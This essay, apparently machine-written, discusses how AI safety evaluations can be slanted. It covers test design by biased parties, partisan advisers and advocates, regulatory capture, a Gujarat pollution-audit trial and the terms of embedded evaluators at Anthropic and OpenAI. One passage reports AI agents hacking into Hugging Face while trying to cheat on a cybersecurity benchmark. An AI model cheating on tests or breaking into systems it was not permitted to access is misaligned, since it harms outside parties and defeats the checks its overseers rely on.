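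A receiver who can't inspect the test may still be able to count the results. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a sender who can tamper as long as the overall share of passes stays the same. If he has announced that 60% of systems will pass, he can't turn failures into passes without someone noticing. He could pass an unsafe system and fail a safe one in its place, but he gains nothing from this if he cares only about the number of approvals. Lin and Liu show that any test such a sender announces is believable.

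Publishing pass rates is thus an easy way to protect against tampering. But it makes the designer fully credible, and a fully credible designer chooses the lenient test. In Lin and Liu's used-car example, which has the same prior and required belief as the 1,000 systems above, the seller's ideal test also has a false-pass rate of 3/7. Counting also requires many results. If an agency tests only ten systems, seven passes instead of the announced six could be due to chance.

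### If a neutral party designs the test

The main objection to this argument is that it assumes that someone with a stake in the result designs the test. Alonso and Câmara acknowledge that if a neutral party designs it, there is no leniency for mistrust to correct, and perfect protection against tampering is best again. In the central-bank example, the firm's average profit from a fully revealing report is χ/2 whenever it trusts the report enough to make a large investment. That is 1/3 when χ is 2/3, but it would be 1/2 if the bank were fully credible.

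Alonso and Câmara reply that companies often can't use neutral designers, because outsiders don't know the business well enough to design a good test. They rely on reports by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that analytics teams working in isolation often failed to provide useful answers. Something similar could be true of AI, since developers know their own systems best.

A neutral designer doesn't have to be as good as the developer, though. The next table uses the same 1,000 systems and adds two arrangements. In one, a neutral party designs a perfect test. In the other, the biased designer still designs the test, but a binding rule limits the false-pass rate to 10%.

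| Who designs the test | Auditing | False-pass rate | Unsafe systems released | Decision-maker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased designer | perfect | 43% | 300 | 0.500 |
| Biased designer | succeeds 67% of the time | 0 | 100 | 0.600 |
| Biased designer, with a 10% limit | perfect | 10% | 70 | 0.615 |
| Neutral designer | perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.650 |

With perfect auditing, any test that passes all the safe systems and fewer than one in seven of the unsafe ones is better for the decision-maker than the best policy of tolerating some tampering. This holds whether a neutral party designs the test or a rule forces a biased designer to do so. In Alonso and Câmara's model, the decision-maker already sees how lenient the test is, so the rule requires no information she lacks. However, she can't commit herself to rejecting a lenient test, and a published standard might let her do so.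 In practice, she may find it hard to measure a false-pass rate of 10%, but she would need the same skill to recognise the stricter test that the chance of tampering is supposed to produce.

Neutral design doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta have modelled tests in which the tested party can, at a cost, falsify what goes into the test rather than the report that comes out. As Kosenko describes their model, the designer wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, and the test Perez-Richet and Skreta construct has a continuous range of results rather than only a pass and a fail. A company would be falsifying the input if it gave an evaluation body a safer version of its system than the one it meant to sell. The body could then report its result honestly and still mislead the government.

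## Evaluators who prefer one answer

In the cases discussed so far, reports were slanted because somebody changed a result or chose a lenient test. An evaluator who does neither can still prefer one answer. Two scientists may run a test properly, agree on the score and still disagree about whether to recommend releasing the system, because one worries more about accidents or had less confidence in the system beforehand.

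An evaluator who sincerely leans toward one answer reports what he believes, unlike an official who gives in to pressure to tamper. But the evaluator needs more or less evidence than other people would before he recommends a release. Rules against tampering don't address this lean, and a ministry can openly hire for it. Economists and political scientists have suggested two reasons why a decision-maker might want to. An objection carries more weight when it comes from someone who usually approves, and people who care about the answer may work harder to find it.

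### An objection from a supporter

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, asked how a rational decision-maker should use imperfect advice, and found that in some reasonable circumstances she should favour sources that lean her own way, even if their advice is no cheaper and she gets no other benefit from the bias. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy. A biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation gives a leader a kind of warning about a dangerous proposal that a neutral adviser can't.

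Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 systems are safe and that the government releases a system if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. A test gives each system a high, middle or low score. Safe systems score high 60% of the time, middle 35% and low 5%, while unsafe ones score high 10% of the time, middle 40% and low 50%.

| Score | Safe systems | Unsafe systems | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
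| High | 480 | 20 | 0.96 |
| Middle | 280 | 80 | 0.78 |
| Low | 40 | 100 | 0.29 |

The government learns only whether its adviser objects to a release, not how the system scored. A cautious adviser objects to systems with middle or low scores. There are 500 of these, and 320 are safe, so her objection lowers the probability that a system is safe from 0.80 to 0.64, and the government releases it anyway. A pro-release adviser objects only to low scores, so his objection lowers the probability to 0.29, and the government stops the release.

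If the government gains 1 from each safe release and loses 1 from each unsafe one, its net gain per 1,000 systems is 600 with no adviser, 600 with the cautious adviser, and 660 with the pro-release adviser.

Suppressing objections at random would not have the same effect. Suppose a manager kept the cautious adviser but randomly suppressed 72% of her objections. The government would then hear 140 objections, as many as it hears from the pro-release adviser, but about 90 of them would concern safe systems, compared with 40 of his. The probability that a system is safe, given that she objected to it, would still be 0.64. The pro-release adviser's objections are convincing because he objects only in the worst cases.

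The cautious adviser could promise to do the same, but after a middle score she would want to break the promise. A government that knows this would keep discounting her objections. The supporter's bias toward release must also be limited. If he were willing to release a system with a 29% chance of being safe, he would never object, and his advice would be useless.

Which bias is more useful depends on what the government would do without advice. If only 300 systems in 1,000 were safe, it would release none of them. Approval from the pro-release adviser would raise the probability that a system is safe to 0.45, which isn't enough to justify release, but approval from the cautious adviser would raise it to 0.72. So a government learns more from an adviser who shares its inclination, whether that is towards release or against it.

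The public may benefit from the pro-release adviser even if it disagrees with him. Suppose the public loses 4 from an unsafe release, so it wants a probability of at least 0.80 that a system is safe before the government releases it. The public then agrees with the cautious adviser about every score. But the government ignores her and releases everything, so the public's net gain is zero. With the pro-release adviser, the public gains 360 per 1,000 systems, close to the 400 it would gain if the government released only systems with high scores.

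These results depend on reducing three scores to a yes or a no. If the evaluation body publishes the scores, the government can see which ones are low and gains 660 whoever writes the recommendation, while the public gains 360. The argument for a supportive adviser therefore applies mainly to findings that a minister can't interpret without help, such as an expert's judgement of whether a model's answers would help somebody build a weapon.

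### Disagreement as a reason to investigate

The example also assumes that the adviser runs the test. In *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, Stephenson (2011) uses a hypothetical panel of three judges to show why the adviser might not. Each judge values a correct ruling at 100 and can find the right answer by doing research, but the effort subtracts 40 from that value. If all three start out thinking there is a 75% chance that the lower court was right, each expects a net value of 75 without research and 60 with it, so nobody does any. If one judge instead puts that chance at 25%, she expects the majority to get it wrong. She expects 25 without research and 60 with it, so she does the research.

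The same reasoning applies to the three-score test. In the next table, the evaluator can show the government the score, and the government releases every system except those with low scores. The table gives the evaluator's gain from testing, measured by the evaluator's own values, with a safe release always worth 1.

| Evaluator | Cost of an unsafe release, in the evaluator's view | Probability of safety the evaluator requires | Evaluator's gain from testing 1,000 systems |
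|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-release | 0.5 | 0.33 | 10 |
| Agrees with the government | 1 | 0.50 | 60 |
| Cautious | 4 | 0.80 | 360 |

Without a test, the government would release every system. The pro-release evaluator therefore already gets nearly everything he wants, and even a little tedious work would put him off testing. The cautious evaluator can only gain from a test, so she has more reason to do the work. But if the government sees only a recommendation, an objection from the pro-release evaluator is more informative, provided he has run the test, which is a reason to appoint him instead. If the government sees the score itself, the cautious evaluator is the better choice because she is more likely to have produced one.

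In *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), Che and Kartik study this incentive when the decision can be any number, such as how widely to release a system. In their model, an adviser wants the same thing as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts, and each knows the other's opinion. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence, and he can hide what he finds but can't forge it.

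Suppose that, without evidence, the government would choose 0 and the evaluator would prefer 1, and that both give new evidence half the weight in their final judgement. Evidence then halves their disagreement. If losses equal the square of the distance from the right choice, and the initial uncertainty about that choice has a variance of 1, finding evidence reduces the evaluator's expected loss by 1.25. For an evaluator who agrees with the government, the reduction is 0.50. The extra 0.75 is the value of persuasion, because the evaluator who starts at 1 expects the evidence to bring the government closer to his view.

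The evaluator also hides moderately bad news, though he reports very bad news. When the evidence points to −1, the government would choose −0.5 if it knew, but the evaluator now thinks 0 is right, so he says he found nothing. When the evidence points to −3, he discloses it because even he now thinks the right choice is −1, and silence would leave the government far too optimistic.

The government expects this and treats silence as a bad sign. If it thinks the evaluator's investigations succeed half the time, it responds to silence by choosing about −0.15. The evaluator wants to avoid that penalty, which gives him another reason to find evidence he can show. Evidence is now worth at least 1.56 to him.

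Che and Kartik find that if an adviser's effort were fixed, the best adviser would be one who agrees with the decision-maker. When the adviser chooses his own effort, some disagreement is always better than none, because a very small difference of opinion makes him work a little harder and leads him to hide almost nothing. His opinion can differ from the decision-maker's in either direction. In models where the decision is yes or no, as in most of the examples here, it is best for the adviser to oppose the decision-maker's initial view. Che and Kartik cite a jury model by Gerardi and Yariv in which the best juror is typically extremely biased against that view.

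The result depends on the evaluator's lean being an opinion about the facts. An evaluator who has only a private stake in wider releases, for example because a developer may hire him later, has no reason to expect the evidence to persuade the government. He still works harder to avoid the penalty for silence, but the evidence he hides offsets that gain. In a numerical example, Che and Kartik find that a small private stake makes the decision-maker worse off and that only a large one can make her better off. A stake increases effort most when the adviser also believes that the facts support the answer he prefers.

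It also depends on the evaluator having someone to persuade. If he makes the decision himself, he can choose 1 without finding any evidence. Che and Kartik call this complacency, and it is an argument for not letting evaluators with strong views make the final decision.

Their evidence from outside the model is thin. They report a simple regression in which majority opinions of the US Supreme Court tend to be longer when more justices dissent. This fits the idea that disagreement causes effort, but a majority that has to answer a dissent would write more pages even if it did no more research. They also admit that an adviser with very different views has less incentive to make an effort if the decision-maker dismisses unwelcome evidence or sees it as a sign of incompetence.

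### Officials who care about policy

Related research examines whom a government should hire when it can't pay officials for results. Canice Prendergast argued in 2007, as Che and Kartik describe it, that society may want officials whose preferences differ from its own because they will work harder. Even if nobody's interests conflict, society would choose people who care more about their clients than the average citizen does. Prendergast also describes agencies that do better with staff who are hostile to their clients, because those clients want something that society doesn't want to give them. If an evaluation body's client is the developer seeking approval, the argument may favour staff who are hard to satisfy. If its client is the public, the argument favours staff who care unusually strongly about public safety, who may well be the same people in practice.

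In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), Sean Gailmard and John Patty model a legislature that can't pay directly for expertise. It can offer officials who become experts some discretion over policy, but only those who care about policy value that reward. Experts therefore tend to have strong policy views, in either direction, and neutral expertise is hard to sustain. This arrangement works only if officials have secure jobs, because expertise takes time to benefit them. Expertise must also be reasonably easy to acquire. Otherwise, according to the summary in Denisenko, Hafer and Landa's *Competence and Advice* (2024), the legislature doesn't reward it.

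In Gailmard and Patty's model, discretion encourages officials to become experts because they receive it only after they do. Che and Kartik's adviser has discretion from the start, which makes him lazy because he can follow his opinion without checking it. A body that only gives advice has little discretion to offer, so it has to rely on staff who want to influence the decision.

Ian Turner's *Political Agency, Oversight, and Bias* adds an overseer who can reject the agent's work. The agent can improve the policy by investing in the capacity to carry it out well. When oversight increases that investment, the principal who appoints the agent gains from choosing one whose bias is opposite to the overseer's, because an agent has to do better work to get approval from an overseer who doesn't share his views. The principal loses this advantage if the overseer is too weak to matter. On this logic,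 a body that reports to a minister eager for releases should have cautious leaders, and one that reports to a fearful minister should have leaders who are more optimistic about the technology.

Strong views can also make a competent adviser less useful. In Denisenko and colleagues' model, the adviser wants to stay closer to the status quo than the leader does. The leader moves policy further in response to evidence from a competent adviser, so that adviser has more to lose by sharing it and may keep quiet when a less competent one would speak.

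Forcing advisers to disclose what they know solves this problem only if they already have the information. If they still have to gather it, competent advisers may decide not to. This suggests pairing a duty to publish with a duty to test, as does Argenziano and Weeds's model of freedom-of-information laws.

### Two opposed evaluators or one neutral body

If people work harder for a cause, a government could appoint one evaluator to look for reasons to restrict AI systems and another to look for reasons to release them. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives the standard argument for this arrangement. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model with three possible decisions, which for AI could be to tighten the current rules, loosen them or leave them alone. The decision goes one side's way if there is evidence only for that side, and the rules stay as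 they are if there is evidence for both sides or neither.

The government can't verify effort or evidence, so it can base pay only on the decision. Suppose each search costs the investigator 1 and finds evidence 30% of the time. A single investigator who is paid a prize whenever the rules change earns it 30% of the time if he searches on one side and 42% of the time if he searches on both. The second search adds only 12 percentage points because it may turn up evidence that cancels what the first one found. To make the second search worthwhile, the prize must be about 8.3, which brings his expected pay to 3.5 for work that costs him 2.

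Two advocates don't have this problem. Each receives a prize only if the decision goes his way, which happens 21% of the time if both search. A prize of about 4.8 is enough to persuade each to search, and their combined expected pay is 2, which equals the cost of the work. If searches succeeded at least half the time, no prize could persuade the single investigator to search a second time, because the second search would not make a rule change more likely.

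This model relies on pay tied to decisions, so it doesn't fit a salaried scientist who would be ashamed to do half an investigation. But the argument may also hold under better contracts. *Partisan Advocates* extends it to contracts that reward the information itself and finds that partisan experts still cost less to hire than impartial ones.

Timing can make the advocates more expensive. If one finds evidence early, the other can no longer win and has no reason to continue unless the government also pays for a draw, which means sometimes paying people who did nothing. With two rounds of searching, a 50% chance that each side has a case and a 60% chance of finding it in any round, the formula of Beniers and colleagues gives each advocate a surplus of about four times the cost of one search. The government can save this money by having the advocates search in turn, as when a spending ministry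 proposes a budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts, but the decision takes longer or rests on less evidence.

Stephenson describes a case in which advocates produce no evidence. A legislature will change the status quo only if two pieces of evidence support the same alternative, and it assigns each piece to a different advocate. Neither can win without the other's evidence, and neither expects the other to provide it, so neither investigates. A neutral investigator responsible for both pieces might look for them. Similarly, if a government would restrict an AI system only when it is dangerous if misused and its safeguards are easy to defeat, it would be a mistake to assign those two questions to rival evaluators.

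Stephenson warns that even when advocates do the research, they may suppress or distort evidence and repeat each other's work. Some repetition is useful, because an advocate can expose evidence the other side hides only if they have found it too. But two evaluation teams would need access to the same unreleased systems and would compete for the same few specialists.

The next table uses the three-score test to estimate roughly what the second team is worth. It assumes that the tests are independent and that the government again loses 1 from an unsafe release, and it leaves out the cost of testing. The opposed evaluators are the cautious and pro-release advisers from before, who each run one test and report only whether they object.

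| Arrangement | Government's gain per 1,000 systems |
|---|---|
| No test | 600 |
| Neutral body, one test, score reported | 660 |
| Opposed evaluators, one test each, government interprets them correctly | 674 |
| Neutral body, two tests, both scores reported | 700 |
| Opposed evaluators, one test each, government holds back whenever they disagree | 446 |

Opposed evaluators do better than a neutral body that runs one test but worse than one that runs two. If they also reported their scores, they would match the two-test body's 700. Opposed evaluators are therefore worth using only if they get a second test done that a neutral body would have skipped. A government that can require two tests and check that they took place doesn't need opposed evaluators.

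The last row shows what happens when the government misinterprets disagreement between the evaluators. They disagree about 428 systems in 1,000, mostly because the cautious one objects so often. Those systems are still at least 70% likely to be safe, so a government with these preferences should release them. If it treats every disagreement as a reason to wait, it does worse than it would with no evaluators. The public in the earlier example, which loses 4 from an unsafe release, would gain from this mistake. It would get 416 per 1,000 systems, compared with 344 if the government interpreted the disagreement correctly.

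Consulting a second adviser can also change what the first one is willing to say. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an ally, or a better-informed but more biased adviser, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may have to stop consulting the ally to keep the informed adviser truthful. If the bias grows further, she replaces the informed adviser.

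## Pressure from the companies being tested

A minister who dislikes an evaluator's findings can replace the head of the agency or cut its budget, and the agency may lose its staff as a result. A developer can do neither, but it holds the model, employs the people who understand it, and can often refuse outsiders access to both, so an agency that offends it may have nothing left to test.

This dependence is greatest when the evidence is deep inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier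 in development. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's controls and procedures as on the model itself. An agency can't examine those controls and procedures by sending questions to a finished model.

### What counts as capture

Capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence moves an agency away from the public interest. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss require this to happen "consistently or repeatedly", in a definition quoted in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, so one softened finding wouldn't count. They also complain that most people who allege capture don't rigorously try to show what caused the decisions they object to.

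An industry can capture its regulators without using money. The legal scholar James Kwak describes "cultural capture," in which regulators come to see things as the industry does, partly because they identify with the people in it. This kind of influence is harder to prove or prevent than bribery. According to ProMarket, Kwak thinks the financial sector won over American regulators before the 2008 crisis partly by convincing them that deregulation served the public.

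### Why some openness to industry might help

Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, argues that some openness to capture can improve regulation, though most writers treat capture as a pure loss. An industry often has to do some work before anybody else can use what it knows, and it has little reason to do that work unless it can influence the agency. The best agency in Tai's model is therefore somewhat capturable, but it starts out more opposed to the industry than the public would like.

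An example with invented numbers shows why these two features go together. An agency chooses a number for how tightly to restrict a new system. The public's loss is the square of the distance between that number and the right one. Without the developer's internal evidence, the right number is uncertain, with a variance of 9. The evidence would remove the uncertainty, but preparing it burdens the developer slightly less than 2 extra points of restriction would. One time in five, the developer has no useful evidence.

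The evidence is as likely to support tighter limits as looser ones. A developer therefore expects to gain nothing by supplying it to an agency that bases its limits only on the evidence, so the developer does not supply it. In the example, capture is the number of points by which the agency relaxes its restrictions for a developer that cooperates.

| Agency's starting position | Points it gives up to a cooperative developer | Does the developer supply evidence? | Public's average loss |
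|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the public | 0 | no | 9.0 |
| 1.6 points stricter | 0 | no | 11.6 |
| Same as the public | 2 | when it can | 5.0 |
| 1.6 points stricter | 2 | when it can | 2.4 |
| Same as the public | 6 | when it can | 30.6 |
| 4.8 points stricter | 6 | when it can | 7.6 |
| Same as the public, with a law that compels disclosure | 0 | when it can | 1.8 |

When the agency cannot compel developers to hand over evidence, the public does best if the agency starts 1.6 points too strict and concedes 2 points to the developer. A strict agency that nobody can sway gets no evidence and restricts too much. Heavy capture does harm even when the agency starts out strict enough to offset most of it, because the agency is then far too strict whenever the developer has nothing to offer.

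A published rule could do nearly as well as the best capturable agency, without any official needing to be open to influence. If the rule made the agency set restrictions 2 points too tight when it received no evidence and exactly right when it did, the public would lose 2.6. However, the agency would have to penalise a developer that really had no evidence to show, and it might be unwilling to do so.

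### Voluntary and compulsory access

Tai's argument requires the industry to know things the agency can't find out alone, which is clearly true of AI developers. It also requires that companies have no better reason to share what they know than the hope of influence, which is less convincing here. Developers let AISI test their models even though it can't relax any rules for them, and in return they learn of vulnerabilities they can fix. They may also want an outsider to vouch for their products.

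The agency must also have something to concede in exchange for information. A regulator can relax a rule and keep the evidence it received in return. CAISI and AISI don't make binding rules, so they can offer a reluctant developer only an easier test, gentler wording or silence. Each of these spoils the information that capture was supposed to produce. The case for a capturable agency is therefore weak where access is voluntary and the evaluator only gives advice, even though that is where the developer has the most power over the agency.

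The European Commission can fine a developer for refusing access, so it doesn't have to be lenient to get cooperation. But demanding documents doesn't produce the results of a test that nobody ran, or show an inspector which of several million files to read first. A legal duty to run certain tests would solve the first problem. The second leaves the inspector partly dependent on the goodwill of the company's engineers, so Tai's argument still has some force there.

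Someone must also want to appoint an agency that is tougher than the public. In Patacconi and Vikander's model, the government favors release more than the public does, so it would not want to appoint one.

Lefebvre and Martimort (2022), in *Delegation, capture and endogenous information structures*, cast doubt on whether industry will be well informed. In their model, Congress decides how much discretion to give an agency that an interest group may influence. Groups whose aims are close to those of Congress gather relevant information, while more extreme groups stay poorly informed. Developers learn a good deal about their models by building them, so the result may not apply to everything they know. The result is more worrying for optional safety tests, which a developer whose aims are far from the legislature's might prefer not to run.

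In the same model, an industry may not want a completely sympathetic agency. As the agency's views move closer to the industry's, they move further from those of Congress, which responds by limiting the agency's discretion. Policy then responds less to the facts, which hurts the industry too.

### Auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the most direct evidence of what happens when a company chooses and pays its own examiner. It reports a two-year randomised trial of factories in western India, run with the state pollution regulator.

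Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm, which the plant hired and paid. Under the system's safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

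The trial covered 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system, and the other half entered a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
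- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants in the old system, without telling those plants' auditors that this might happen. The auditors had reported 7% of plants as above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where a false figure looks plausible and attracts little attention.

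The next table covers all the pollutants. Its last two rows assume that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation. The third row corresponds to the agency bias, *q*, of the earlier models.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Violations that auditors reported as compliance (*q*) | 65% | 14% |
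| Chance that a reported pass was true | 66% | 92% |

The new system worked by changing how auditors behaved, rather than by attracting more honest people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the difference in reported pollution remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports under the two systems. These auditors became much more truthful when the client could no longer hire or dismiss them and somebody was checking their work, although some psychologists had suggested that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's affairs.

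Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, emissions from plants in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those from other plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear, since the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest reports to a body without such powers might have had much less effect.

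### What the trial leaves open

The trial introduced all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each one needed the others. Without re-checks, a plant could still bribe an auditor whom the central pool had already paid, and without random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues also have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped separately.

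The trial provides no evidence about political influence, because everyone in charge of it wanted accurate readings. The regulator helped design the new system, and the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors. Paying auditors from a central pool makes them independent of the client but dependent on whoever controls the pool. If that were a government eager to declare factories clean, auditors might still file false reports, but to please the government instead of the client.

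The Gujarat case shows how one regulator treated evidence it knew to be slanted. Before the trial, the regulator thought the audits too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. In Patacconi and Vikander's model, the government becomes cautious when it distrusts a report, but Gujarat's regulator stopped paying attention, which fits the usual argument for insulation more closely.

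Measuring pollution is also easier than testing AI systems in that it requires less help from the company. Once inside the factory, an auditor can take his own sample from the chimney, whereas an AI evaluator needs the developer to supply the system, explain its records and often provide the computers.

### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

Under voluntary agreements with CAISI or AISI, the government chooses and pays the evaluators, and the agency designs the tests, sometimes with a contractor. The developer can't dismiss the evaluators, but it can decline to take part.

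In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Two people told Reuters that the companies then sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict editorial control. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

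Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings, and METR can dispute the redactions in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

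METR is the only evaluator on the highest of three planned tiers. Evaluators on the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval. Those on the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty directly for its work and also runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide notes. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

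OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. One was Transluce, a non-profit research lab, whose staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each staff member who takes part and decides on any request for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

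Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats its right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest candidates. OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

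METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes all four choices but argues that the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

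| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who designs the tests | Who can refuse or end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI or AISI, under voluntary agreements | Government | Government | The agency | Developer |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Non-profits were to use their own funds | METR | Anthropic |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unsettled in September | Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce, except for computing | Mostly OpenAI, whose tests it reviews | OpenAI |
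| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | Unsettled | Unsettled | The company |
| EU AI Office | Law | European Commission | European Commission | Nobody, lawfully |

The voluntary accord calls for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but it leaves funding, access and reporting unsettled, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reposted CNBC article. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its new assessments towards its commitments under the accord. The same evaluators can therefore satisfy both promises.

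California and Illinois have passed laws on AI auditors and audits. Developers can't refuse an audit that the law requires, but the auditor still depends on them unless the law also specifies who selects and pays auditors. Gujarat's plants were also legally required to undergo audits, on penalty of closure, and many filed false reports from auditors they had chosen.

### Access in place of fees

A non-profit that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for future access. Transluce hopes for broader access to OpenAI in early 2027, on terms the two haven't finalised. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review. An evaluator in that position has some reason to be agreeable, as an auditor in Gujarat did when he wanted a plant to hire him again.

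The incentive to be lenient is probably weaker for AI evaluators. A plant in Gujarat needed only a document to file, but a developer wants people to believe the report, and few would believe praise from an evaluator known to be lenient. This protects the public only if readers can tell lenient evaluators from strict ones. It also works better when evaluators have several clients, because an evaluator with only one has much more to lose from offending it. Yet the companies, to protect trade secrets, have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

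UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. The comparison leaves out that a bank can't choose its inspectors or remove them when an agreed period ends. Bank supervision has that protection, yet Kwak still drew his examples of cultural capture from it.

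Some limits on publication hide more than others. When METR publicly disputes a redaction, readers know that something is missing and can ask why. Readers can also learn of a gap when Apollo wants to report what an OpenAI employee said. Apollo must either confirm the point independently or get a formal attestation from OpenAI, and if OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can say so. A ban on all results about internal-only models gives readers no such clue, because it covers good and bad results alike.

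Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an employee who fears dismissal will say less to an evaluator, even if the evaluator has a generous contract.

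A developer's influence may begin with the choice of what to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by a developer. This gives both sides a clear target, but a developer that drafts the claims can leave out the ones it doubts. In Apollo's pilot, evaluators get access only for agreed claims, models and periods. Having someone other than the developer choose the claims would solve part of the problem, for the same reason that separating the design of a test from the reporting of its results can lead to stricter tests.

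### Borrowing from the Gujarat reforms

In a comparable reform for AI, a body outside the industry would randomly assign evaluators to developers, pay the evaluators from a common fund and send a second team to repeat some of their work. Random assignment would be difficult now because so few organisations can do the evaluations, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Central payment would be easier because a levy on developers could finance it without letting any developer choose which evaluator to pay.

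Decision-makers can base repeat tests on earlier results instead of choosing them at random. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) studies when a decision-maker should ask an interested party for more evidence. Its main example is liver transplants in the United States, where hospitals promptly report test results that would move a patient up the waiting list and tend to delay those that would move him down. In the paper's model, the interested party can hide a result but can't forge one. If the party would gain by running tests unasked and disclosing only good news, the decision-maker should be more likely to request another test after a favourable report than after an unfavourable one.

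For AI, this means re-testing the systems that passed. The auditors in Gujarat could forge results, which the model rules out, but their false reports were also mostly passes. Auditors reported about two-thirds of the readings in the new system as passes. If the engineering colleges had used all their visits to re-check those, their chance of re-checking any given false pass would have risen from 20% to about 30%, at no extra cost.

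## What happened when governments influenced official evidence

Patacconi and Vikander's model assumes that people discount evidence by about the right amount when they know it is slanted. Governments have interfered with inflation figures, intelligence dossiers and budget forecasts, so there is some evidence on how readers respond. That evidence is fairly good for the public but much weaker for ministers, and the moderating effect depends on how ministers respond.

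### Inflation figures in Argentina

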